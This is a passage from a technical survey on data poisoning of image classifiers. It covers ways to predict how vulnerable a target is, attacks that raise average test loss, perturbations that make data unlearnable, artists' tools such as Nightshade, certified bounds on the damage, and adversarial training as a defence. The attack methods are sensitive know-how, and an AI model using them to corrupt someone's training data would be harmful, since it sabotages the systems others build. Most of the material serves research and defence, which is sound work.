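Xu and colleagues propose four ways to predict, without running an attack, how hard a target is to poison. Two use predictions made during clean training. For these, they train 100 models on clean data for 40 epochs each and record how often the models classify a test image correctly across all epochs. When the true label is unknown, they instead record how often the most common prediction occurs. Images that the models get right early and consistently should be harder to poison.

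The other two predictors depend on the class the attacker wants. The "poisoning distance" is the smallest single step along the negative gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ that makes the clean model predict that class. The fourth predictor is a theoretical lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed for training to converge to the parameters produced by that step.

One experiment compared, for each CIFAR-10 class, the 50 test images that clean models classified most consistently with the 50 they classified least consistently. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases in the first group and 94% in the second. Perturbing more of the training data can hide such differences in vulnerability. For dogs, the success rates were 26% and 66% when 0.1% of the data was perturbed, but 96% and 99% when 1% was perturbed.

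The final model's confidence could not replace this history. In one comparison, it averaged 99.85% on the images that were harder to poison and 99.99% on the easier ones.

Some targets are easy to attack because clean models already tend to misclassify them, so an attacker gains little by corrupting those predictions. Xu and colleagues show a picture of a car that clean models classified correctly only 3% of the time and on which attacks succeeded 99% of the time. For the two predictors that depend on the class, they removed the 1,135 of 9,000 combinations in which the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. Each predictor then correctly identified which of two such classes was easier for the attacker for eight of the ten true classes.

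The predictors are also much weaker away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between the rate of correct predictions and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, it was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class, the pattern did not hold, and in one test the least consistently classified images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes the training history noisy.

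Koh and Liang had suggested measuring vulnerability by the size of the gradient $g$ of the test loss with respect to the training inputs. The poisoning distance measures only how far the parameters must move before the prediction flips, whereas $g$ also depends, through the mixed derivatives $M_i$, on how far perturbations of the available training images can move them. Two test images with the same poisoning distance can therefore differ in how hard they are to attack if the training set contains many images that push the model towards one wrong answer and few that push it towards the other.

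## Experiments that raise the average test loss

An average-loss attacker can't choose an easy target, and the average test loss of a well-trained model barely responds to small parameter shifts. Demontis and colleagues studied what determines the damage in this case. If $g$ is the victim's gradient and the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, the linear prediction under an $\ell_2$ limit is

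$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.

The predicted damage thus depends on the size of the victim's gradient, $\|g\|_2$, and its alignment with the surrogate's, $\cos\varphi$. Demontis and colleagues also consider the variability of the loss surface, which is not in the formula. They define it as the variance of the attacker's objective at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples from the same distribution. If it is high, a maximum that the attacker finds on the surrogate may not exist on the victim.

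### Gradient size, alignment and variability in practice

They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, and on classifiers that tell one famous person from five others in photographs. For the digits, they trained on 500 images and added up to 125 poisoned ones. They used four algorithms: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with a curved boundary, logistic regression and ridge classification. They compared strong and weak regularisation for each algorithm over ten random splits of the data.

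On the digits, the weakly regularised version of each of the four algorithms had larger gradients, and the attack damaged it more. On the faces, the difference in damage was statistically significant for every algorithm except logistic regression ($p=0.10$). These results agree with the linear theory, but regularisation changes more than the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient size. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes between different algorithms.

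The poisoned digits also fit the theory. Barely altered digits greatly harmed weakly regularised support vector machines, but the attack had to alter digits visibly to harm strongly regularised ones.

Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradient was more closely aligned with the victim's. The poisoned images were then more similar to those of a white-box attack, and the damage came closer to white-box damage. The best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the victim. For some pairs, however, poison made on the surrogate did more damage than poison made on the victim. That is impossible in the linear theory, because the cosine between two gradients can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local maximum, which means these attacks had moved well beyond the region where a single gradient describes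 the loss.

Variability mattered less than alignment. Among support vector machine surrogates, higher variability even went with better transfer. On the face data, the strength of the surrogate's regularisation made no significant difference, possibly because each training set had only 300 images.

Demontis and colleagues did not craft poison on neural networks because they considered the bilevel optimisation problem too hard to solve efficiently for those models. Poison crafted on strongly regularised linear surrogates did little harm to neural networks or random forests. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few unusual samples without changing their predictions on other inputs. The attacker was also not restricted to a norm ball, so the experiments test which models are vulnerable but not how much damage a given radius allows.

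### Following the gradient while the model trains

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked networks trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Their method, total gradient descent ascent, alternates 20 ordinary training steps on the combined clean and poisoned data with one attacker step that raises the loss on held-out images. The attacker's step uses the product of the mixed derivative, the inverse Hessian and the test gradient. This product is the gradient from the linear theory, computed at the model's current parameters instead of at an optimum.

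The attacker trains a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones with the same labels, rather than adjusting each image individually. This network first learns to reproduce its input, so the poisoned images start out close to real ones, but the attack sets no limit on how far they can move after that.

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the training set, and the victim trained from scratch. Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 99.13% to 98.02% for a small convolutional network on MNIST. Flipping labels lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 0.16 points, and an adapted version of MetaPoison lowered it by 2.05 points. The attack on the ResNet took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

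Lu and colleagues also ran two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with the share of poison fixed at 3%, and both became weaker as the training set grew. This may be because the gradient of the average test loss tends to shrink with more training data. To first order, a fixed share of poisoned samples should shift the parameters by about the same amount whatever the size of the dataset, and that shift raises the loss less when the gradient is smaller.

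### Choosing the bad model first

A year later, the same group reversed the order of the problem. In gradient cancelling, which Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced, the attacker first corrupts the parameters of a trained model directly to get a bad model $\theta_b$. The attacker then looks for $m$ poisoned samples $(\tilde x_j,y_j)$ that would hold the training process there:

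$$\nabla R(\theta_b)+\frac{\rho}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_\theta L(\tilde x_j,y_j;\theta_b)=0$$

Here $R$ is the average loss on the clean data and $\rho$ is the number of poisoned samples per clean sample. The search minimises the length of the vector on the left. The parameters stay fixed during the search, so the attacker needs the mixed derivative of each poisoned sample but no inverse Hessian. The method also does not assume a small parameter shift, so $\theta_b$ can be far from the original model.

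For some models, no poison can satisfy this equation unless there is enough of it. Take logistic regression, and let $t=y\,\theta_b^\top x$ be the margin by which the bad model gets a sample right. The component of that sample's gradient along $\theta_b$, multiplied by the length of $\theta_b$, is $-t/(1+e^t)$. This never falls below about −0.28, however far away the sample lies. If the same quantity averages $c>0$ on the clean data, the attacker needs

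$$\rho\ge\frac{c}{0.28}$$

If the bad model misclassifies every clean sample by a margin of 1, then $c=0.73$ and the attacker needs about 260 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. If the margin is only 0.1, then $c=0.05$ and 19 per 100 can be enough. Accuracy is zero in both cases, so the threshold depends on how confident the model is in its wrong predictions. The calculation assumes the poisoned inputs can take any value. Limiting their pixel values or confining them to a norm ball can only raise the number required.

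Lu and colleagues contrast this with least-squares regression, where any amount of poison can produce any model. That result holds only if the attacker can choose labels freely. With half the squared error as the loss, the corresponding quantity is $t(t-y)$, where $t=\theta_b^\top x$ is now the prediction. This quantity can't fall below $-y^2/4$, so an attacker who must use labels of 1 or −1 faces a threshold in regression too.

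For neural networks, passing the threshold is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. Lu and colleagues report the two-class threshold even for ten classes because it matched their experiments better, although the proved minimum for ten classes is about a quarter of that value. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they give 1.29 poisoned samples per clean one, while the proved minimum is about 0.33.

The threshold is also the amount of poison needed to reach one particular bad model, and an attacker can do much of the damage with less. The bad ResNet-18 was 21.69 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. With only 3% poison, far below either threshold, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. Adding as much poison as there was clean data increased the drop to only 18.33 points.

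These results depended partly on allowing impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data on MNIST, the damage from 3% poison fell from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for a convolutional network.

### Metagradients through the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the same kind of network using exact derivatives through training. The attacker could change 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training samples, or 2.5%. The attacker starts with the original samples and computes the derivative of the validation loss with respect to them through all 12 epochs of training. The attacker then moves each value a small step in the direction that raises this loss, returns any out-of-range values to the permitted range, and repeats the process. Engstrom and colleagues tested the poison at each stage by training a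 new model from fresh random parameters on a reshuffled dataset.

Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference from its earlier results to their requirement that pixel values be valid.

The attacker had the advantage of a training routine designed to respond smoothly to changes in the data. When Engstrom and colleagues used the same poisoned data in an ordinary training routine, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This result is more realistic because a real attacker can't choose the victim's routine.

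The experiment is good evidence that derivatives can guide an average-loss attack on a network whose random seed the attacker doesn't know. But it doesn't show that small perturbations are enough, because each pixel could take any valid value. That is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 255 on the usual scale, while most attacks on images use a radius of 4 to 16. The attack could also change the labels, whereas gradient cancelling, as Lu and colleagues ran it, changes only the images. This difference may explain part of gradient cancelling's disadvantage. And because the attacker recomputed the derivative after each step, the 14-point fall doesn't measure how accurately any single linear prediction forecast the damage.

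### Turning harmful gradients into images

In some systems, many computers train a model together by sending in gradients instead of data, so a malicious participant can send any gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how much of this power an attacker keeps when it can only supply data. The attacker first computes a gradient that would ruin the model, then searches for images whose gradients are close to it.

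The most effective version shifts each entry of the average gradient by a multiple of its normal spread. With plain SGD and 1% poison in every batch, this made three out of four training runs on CIFAR-10 diverge, and the models did no better than chance. With Adam, training did not collapse. Even at 20% poison, the best accuracy of a small convolutional network fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the network needed 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam rescales the gradients, which stops training from diverging so abruptly.

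An attacker who could send gradients directly reduced the model's accuracy to chance under both Adam and SGD, even when only 1% of the gradients were malicious. Having to supply valid images therefore weakened the attack greatly under Adam, but much less under SGD.

Bouaziz and colleagues then varied the limits on the images while keeping SGD. The attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when the images had to be valid, and weakest when they also had to stay close to real ones. They give the last limit as an $\ell_1$ distance of 32/255. Taken literally, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this would allow a total change of only 32 intensity levels across all 3,072 values of an image. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 32/255 would be far looser. The result therefore shows that the closeness requirement weakens the attack, but not how strong the attack is at a commonly used radius.

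This attacker sees the model's parameters throughout training and adds new poison at every step, which Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now. Someone who plants poisoned images on a website gets only one attempt, before training begins.

### Small changes to every image

Small changes do far more damage when they are made to the whole training set. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made such changes without trying to solve the two-level problem. They trained a network on clean data, fixed its parameters, and perturbed every training image to raise the network's loss on that image. This is an ordinary test-time attack applied to training images. The images keep their correct labels, and the victim trains a new network on them from scratch.

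In another version, each class has a fixed partner, and the attacker perturbs all the images in the class until the fixed network classifies them as the partner. For example, the attacker might perturb a picture of a hen towards "ostrich" but keep the label "hen". The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, with $\ell_\infty$ radii on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation of the training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
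|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 66.6% |
| Radius 4, any wrong class | 40.1% | 45.1% |
| Radius 4, fixed partner class | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| Radius 8, any wrong class | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| Radius 8, fixed partner class | 7.3% | 1.5% |

At a radius of 8, the poisoned models scored below the 10% that random guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.5%. The attack also worked on four other architectures, although the attacker had used only a ResNet-18 to craft it.

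Huang, Ma and co-workers had taken the opposite approach in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), alternating between training a surrogate and perturbing the images to lower its loss. An image whose loss is already close to zero produces almost no gradient, so the network learns little from its real content. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, these error-minimising perturbations reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 19.9% at a radius of 8. Gradient matching, adapted to raise the average loss, reduced it to only 53.7%.

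Perturbations that raise the loss and perturbations that lower it both ruin the trained model, because both add a faint pattern that correlates with the label. The network can learn that pattern instead of what the picture shows.

### Evidence for a shortcut

Fowl and colleagues relabeled each perturbed image with the wrong class that the fixed network assigned to it. A new network trained on these images did almost as well on clean pictures as one trained on clean data, so the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. A network trained with the original labels learns, for example, to associate ostrich-like features with the label "hen", which explains how its accuracy on clean pictures can fall below chance. It couldn't correctly classify even the unperturbed originals of its training images.

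On ImageNet, perturbing images towards any wrong class raises the fixed network's loss more directly than perturbing them towards partner classes, but it did much less damage. Fowl and colleagues suspect that it pushed images from many classes towards the same few wrong ones, so the patterns didn't help the new network tell the labels apart. These results also suggest that a consistent link between pattern and label matters more than the loss on the original network.

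Stronger evidence comes from patterns computed without a network. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning (2022)* uses a simple rule to generate each value in a pattern from its neighbours. These patterns lowered accuracy more than error-maximising or error-minimising perturbations on almost every architecture tested. Other researchers have used random patterns that a linear classifier can separate, or changed a single pixel according to the class. None of these methods uses the victim's Hessian, its mixed derivatives or the gradient of its test loss.

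The victim model still needs enough training to learn the pattern. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective (2022)* reports that the strongest error-maximising perturbation did less damage when the victim trained for fewer epochs.

### Why the linear prediction misses it

A small regression shows how the linear theory can completely fail to account for a shortcut. The labels are 1 or −1, and each sample has two features. The first is the label plus noise with a variance of 1. The second is zero in every sample, like a pixel that is always black. With half the squared error as the loss and a weak ridge penalty of $\lambda=0.0001$, training gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0. The average test loss is 0.25.

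Now the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to the second feature if the label is 1 and subtracts $\varepsilon$ if it is −1. That feature predicts the label perfectly, and training moves weight from the first feature to the second. The weight on the first feature becomes

$$\theta_1=\frac{1}{2+\lambda+(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon^2/\lambda}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The second feature is still zero in clean test samples, so the model's output is close to zero for all of them. The test loss rises to 0.49, almost the same as for a model that always outputs 0.

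The linear prediction is no change, because the formula depends on $\varepsilon$ only through $\varepsilon^2$ and so has zero slope at $\varepsilon=0$. An attacker who followed the gradient $g$ would never change the second feature, because its entry in $g$ is zero for every sample. But the training loss is almost flat in that direction, which makes the quadratic term so large that $\theta_1$ has halved by $\varepsilon=0.014$.

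Photographs probably have many such directions, in which natural images hardly vary and a faint pattern stands out. A network trained from scratch also learns its features from the perturbed images, so it may end up far from the clean model. The linear theory describes only small movements around the clean model, so it can't describe a switch to a different way of telling the classes apart.

### Comparing the methods, and what clean images change

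In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) compared nine ways of perturbing a whole dataset, most of them from 2021 to 2023. Their own method blurs all images of a class with one random filter, then partly undoes the blur with a second filter fitted to that class, which leaves a faint texture specific to the class. The method doesn't confine perturbations to a norm ball, so its results don't correspond to any particular radius.

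The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images. In the "without labels" column, the network learned its features from unlabelled images, and only a final linear layer used the labels. In the "compressed" column, the victim converted the training images to greyscale and compressed them heavily as JPEGs.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Without labels | Compressed | Only 80% of images perturbed |
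|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 90.6% | 82.4% | – |
| Error-minimising | 32.5% | 88.5% | 82.1% | 85.8% |
| Error-maximising | 12.5% | 75.8% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Autoregressive | 11.0% | 86.9% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| Class filters | 10.4% | 43.2% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

The first three methods lose most of their effect when the network learns its features without labels, which is expected if the damage comes from a link between pattern and label. Compression removes almost all of their effect, presumably by erasing the faint patterns. The class filters keep much more of their effect in both cases. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, they reduced accuracy from 77.7% to 2.0% with ordinary training and from 71.0% to 9.3% when the network learned its features without labels.

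Leaving a fifth of the images clean protected the model against every method. For the error-maximising perturbation, accuracy fell by about 81 points when all images were perturbed but by only 6 when 80% were. If the effects of separate samples added up, as they do to first order, perturbing 80% of the images should do about 80% of the damage. Accuracy need not follow the loss exactly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The clean images lack the added pattern, so the network has to learn what the images show to fit them.

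Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images did about as well as networks trained on the clean images alone. Fowl and colleagues found the same for their method. The perturbed images contribute little to the model, but they don't stop it from learning from the clean ones.

### Owners who perturb their own pictures

The owner of a training set can alter all of it, which few outside attackers could do. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social-media company could perturb its users' pictures before publishing them, so that anyone who collects them gets poor training data. The company would be the "attacker" in the two-level problem, and whoever copied the pictures without permission would be the victim.

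One person controls only a tiny share of a dataset, but may control every picture of one class. Fowl and colleagues tested this with face recognition by perturbing only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. At a radius of 8, the model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Error-minimising perturbations lowered it to 16%. The share of perturbed images within a class probably matters more than the share in the whole dataset. In the CIFAR-10 mixtures, every class still had clean examples. The protection may fail for the same reason if a company has already collected older, unaltered photographs of the person.

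Owners are also at a disadvantage because they must choose the perturbation before they know how anyone will train on their pictures. Someone who collects the pictures can later compress them, learn features without labels, or try several methods and keep the best. Lu and colleagues cite criticism that such tools give their users "a false sense of security".

Artists have similar tools for text-to-image models. Shan and co-workers designed Glaze (2023) to stop these models from imitating an artist's style. Their later tool, Nightshade (2024), alters pictures so that a model trained on them responds wrongly to prompts containing a chosen word, which is closer to a targeted attack than to an attack on average loss.

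According to Huang and colleagues, the work on both tools also found that clean data weaken the effect, but that artists could still protect their own work even when most other art was unprotected. This is plausible because a particular style or an uncommon word appears in only a small part of a large collection, so relatively few altered pictures can make up much of the data for that style or word.

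The effect of Nightshade on deployed image generators is unknown. Measuring it would require knowing how many altered pictures a company had collected, whether its filtering or compression had removed the perturbations, and how the same model would have behaved without the perturbations. Outsiders rarely have any of this information. A wrong picture from a commercial generator is weak evidence of poisoning because these models also make mistakes when trained on clean data.

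## Proven limits on the damage and training methods that reduce it

An attack experiment measures the damage from one attack, which may be less than the worst case. For example, with the same amount of poison, gradient cancelling lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy more than twice as much as total gradient descent ascent, an earlier attack by the same group.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the training data can do more than a stated amount of damage. The worst-case damage lies between the damage done by the strongest known attack and the limit proved by the best certificate. The linear prediction can be above or below the worst case, so it can't replace either the attack or the certificate.

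### Following every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies ordinary training runs without changing the training method. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the run and can change up to $n$ inputs in each batch, each by at most $\varepsilon$. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower limit $\theta^L$ and an upper limit $\theta^U$ for each parameter. These limits form a box that contains every parameter vector the attacker could have produced so far.

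The box starts as a single point because the attacker can't change the starting parameters. At each step, the method bounds every sample's parameter gradient twice. The first bound, $u_i$, is an upper limit on one component of the gradient for the unaltered sample $i$ and any parameters in the box, so it covers the effects of earlier poison. The second, $\tilde u_i$, also lets the input move anywhere in its norm ball. Since the attacker can alter at most $n$ samples, the average gradient over a batch of $B$ samples is at most

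$$G^U=\frac1B\Big[\sum_{i=1}^B u_i+\operatorname{top}_n(\tilde u_i-u_i)\Big]$$

where $\operatorname{top}_n$ adds up the $n$ largest values. A matching calculation gives a lower limit $G^L$. A high gradient pushes the parameter down, so the new limits are

$$\theta^L\leftarrow\theta^L-\eta\,G^U,\qquad \theta^U\leftarrow\theta^U-\eta\,G^L$$

If the old box contains every reachable parameter vector, so does the new one. By induction, the same is true of the final box.

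The method bounds the gradients by passing intervals instead of single numbers forward and backward through the network. For example, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and its input between 3 and 4, their product lies between 3 and 8. For the forward pass, Sosnin and colleagues also bound the network with linear functions, which is often more accurate in deep networks, and keep whichever bound is tighter.

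After training, similar calculations bound each class's score for a test input over the whole final box. If the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible scores of all the others, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds and the prediction is correct. In regression, the box gives an upper bound on the test loss. Subtracting the clean loss from this bound and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound on the loss amplification.

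The certificate holds at a finite radius and for networks with many minima, because it doesn't rely on a slope at zero perturbation. However, it applies only to a single training run with fixed starting parameters, data order and settings.

### Why the box keeps widening

In the model that learns the mean of 1, 2 and 6, suppose the attacker may move each input by up to 0.3. Training starts at $\theta = 3$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is $\theta$ minus the mean of the inputs, and that mean can lie anywhere between 2.7 and 3.3. After one step the box runs from 2.97 to 3.03, which is exactly the range of values the attacker can produce.

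After the second step, the calculated range runs from 2.937 to 3.063, although the attacker can only reach values between 2.943 and 3.057. The lower limit is too low because the calculation starts from $\theta=2.97$ but subtracts the gradient for $\theta=3.03$, and the parameter can't have both values at once.

| Training steps | True largest shift | Largest shift the box allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
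| 2 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| 50 | 0.298 | 34.9 |

In a direction with curvature $h$, a training step multiplies an existing gap between two runs by $1-\eta h$. The update rule for the box instead multiplies its width by $1+\eta h$ and can never make it narrower. The bound is therefore loosest in directions of high curvature, where real training erases the effects of earlier poison fastest.

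The proven limits are looser for larger models. With a quadratic loss, uncertainty in one parameter widens the limits on every other parameter with which it shares a nonzero Hessian entry. These contributions add up as absolute values, even where they would cancel in a real training run. Sosnin and colleagues point out that interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and that the $n$ worst samples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. Large batches tighten the limits because they dilute a fixed number of altered samples.

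### Certified results and the gap to real attacks

Sosnin and colleagues therefore trained for at most three passes through the data, with batches of 6,000 to 60,000 samples, whereas a batch of 128 is common for CIFAR-10. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use from 11 features. The certificate remained informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 samples in every batch. The bounds widened as the number of altered samples, the radius, and the network's depth and width increased.

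In another experiment, closer to the image attacks, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell healthy retinal scans from diseased ones, using a method that made it resistant to input perturbations. They then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a new disease class and possibly altered by an attacker. The certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could change pixel values by 0.02 in about 500 scans per batch (about 5 of 255 intensity levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Against a weaker attacker, fine-tuning on the suspect scans is guaranteed to leave the model more accurate than not using them.

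Sosnin and colleagues say that certification typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But their timings range from 1.3 times as long for a model that steers a car to nearly ten times as long for the retinal scans.

The bounds were also compared with simple attacks. On the household data, the attacker moved 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs in each batch by up to 0.02 to push chosen parameters as far as possible. The parameters stayed close to their clean values, while the box extended further. This gap could come from a weak attack or from a loose bound.

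Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, separated the two causes on a problem small enough that they could try every possible attack. They trained a model with 10 parameters on 128 samples for 14 steps and allowed the attacker to flip one label. Interval bounds on the parameters had a total width of 339.7. Writing the entire training run as a single optimisation problem and solving it exactly reduced the total width to 15.3. For each parameter, some real label flip reached the exact limits, so the interval bounds were 22 times too wide.

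Treating each step exactly but reducing the result to a box between steps gave a total width of 198.5, so more than half of the excess came from those boxes. The exact calculation took 54 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for the intervals, and its running time grows rapidly with network size, batch size and the number of steps. This test used a flipped label, not a perturbed input, but the boxes accumulate errors in the same way for both.

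### Certificates for very wide networks

Very wide neural networks are almost linear in their parameters, so their training can be analyzed without following it step by step. Gosch and co-workers (2024) used the neural tangent kernel, which describes the limit of infinite width, to turn a neural network into an equivalent support vector machine. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a fixed set of equations and inequalities describes its optimum. These constraints replace the inner problem of the attack, which is to train the model on the poisoned data, so no errors build up over the training steps.

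Sosnin and colleagues, comparing the kernel approach with their own Abstract Gradient Training, point out that the kernel certificates are deterministic only for infinitely wide networks and cover fewer kinds of attacker. The kernel also leaves out the way a real network's features change during training, and a poisoner who perturbs every image can exploit those changes. Abstract Gradient Training analyses the real network, but its analysis is looser than the kernel approach's analysis of an idealised one.

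### Adversarial training as an upper bound

A certificate measures a training run's vulnerability but doesn't reduce it. Adversarial training can reduce it. At each step, this method moves every training input to the point within a chosen radius where the current model's loss is highest, then trains on the moved inputs. Researchers developed it to defend against attacks on test inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that it also limits the damage from small changes to training inputs.

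Suppose the attacker moved an input $x$ to $\hat x=x+\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. For any model $f$ with loss $\ell$,

$$\ell(f(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(\hat x+\xi),y)$$

because $\xi=-\delta$ is one of the permitted moves and leads straight back to $x$. Averaging over the data shows that the model's average loss on the clean data (its clean risk) is at most its average worst-case loss around the poisoned data (its adversarial risk). Adversarial training minimises the second quantity, so it minimises an upper bound on the first.

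Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions. They measure the distance between two distributions as the smallest radius such that moving each point of the first by at most that radius, without changing its label, can produce the second. This distance is symmetric, so if the poisoned distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, the clean one also lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. The proof does not require a Hessian, a convex loss or a small $\varepsilon$.

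The triangle inequality extends the result, because every point within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat x$ lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$. If adversarial training finds the true minimum, the resulting model's clean risk is at most the lowest adversarial risk that any model of the same type could achieve on the clean data at radius $2\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't depend on which perturbations the attacker chose.

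In the earlier regression with a shortcut, a perturbation of size 0.1 in an otherwise empty feature raised the test loss from 0.25 to 0.49. With adversarial training at the same radius, one of the allowed perturbations resets that feature to zero in every sample. Any weight on the feature can then only raise the worst-case loss, so training leaves the weight at zero. The useful feature keeps a weight of about 0.475, and the test loss is 0.251. The upper bound therefore covers an attack that the linear prediction missed.

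### Useful features that the defence discards

Tao and colleagues use a model with one strong feature and many weak ones to explain both the benefit and the drawback. The two classes are normally distributed. Depending on the label, the strong feature has a mean of 1 or −1, and each of the $d$ weak features has a mean of $\eta$ or $-\eta$. The attacker and the defender both use an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$. The table gives the error rates of the best linear classifier of each kind on clean test data, calculated for $\eta=0.01$, $d=10{,}000$ and a standard deviation of 1.

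| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Weak features reversed | 50% | 15.9% |
| Weak features tripled | 10.3% | 7.9% |

When the attacker reverses the weak features, ordinary training learns to use them the wrong way round. Adversarial training ignores them, because the attacker could have reversed any feature this weak. However, the weak features are useful on clean data, and ignoring them doubles the error. When the attacker triples the weak features instead, adversarial training reduces their weights to almost exactly the right values.

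### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested six average-loss attacks that perturbed the training images within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The defender used the same radius. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, from one run per setting.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
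|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Perturbations from a generator trained on the two-level problem | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Towards a fixed wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Towards the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, towards the correct class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
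| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy in every case, but it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points when the training data was not poisoned. A variant that trains on less extreme perturbations lowered it by 7.2 points. The defence is also slow. Tao and colleagues used seven gradient steps to search for each worst-case input, so every training step required about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

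The bound is much weaker than these accuracies suggest. Adversarial risk is usually far above clean risk, so an attack designed against adversarial training might do more damage than the six in the table without contradicting the theorem. The seven-step search may also miss the worst input, in which case the adversarial loss that the defender measures can be too low to serve as a guaranteed upper bound. Finally, the theorem concerns the average over a distribution, while the defender has only a finite sample, so the result for new test points depends on how well the model generalises, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

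The defender must also choose a radius without knowing the attacker's. The proof applies only if the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's, but a larger radius loosens the bound. In practice, a radius smaller than the attacker's worked best. Against attacks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the best defensive radius was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack.

The shape of the set of permitted perturbations also matters. In one dataset, each image consists of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit alone reveals the class. Ordinary networks rely only on the digit. Adversarial training with a uniform $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 didn't change this, and when the digits were random, a VGG-16 network had an accuracy of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit but none to the photograph,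 which raised that accuracy to 91.2%. This required knowing which part of the image contained the shortcut.

A low average loss also doesn't protect a particular test point. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that adversarial training reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack only from 75% to 60%.

### Penalising input gradients

A cheaper relative of adversarial training adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

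$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\frac\kappa2\|\nabla_xL(x_i,y_i;\theta)\|_2^2\Big]$$

To first order, moving an input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst $\ell_2$ direction raises its loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_2$, so both methods discourage large input gradients. Granziol penalises the squared norm, which is easier to analyse.

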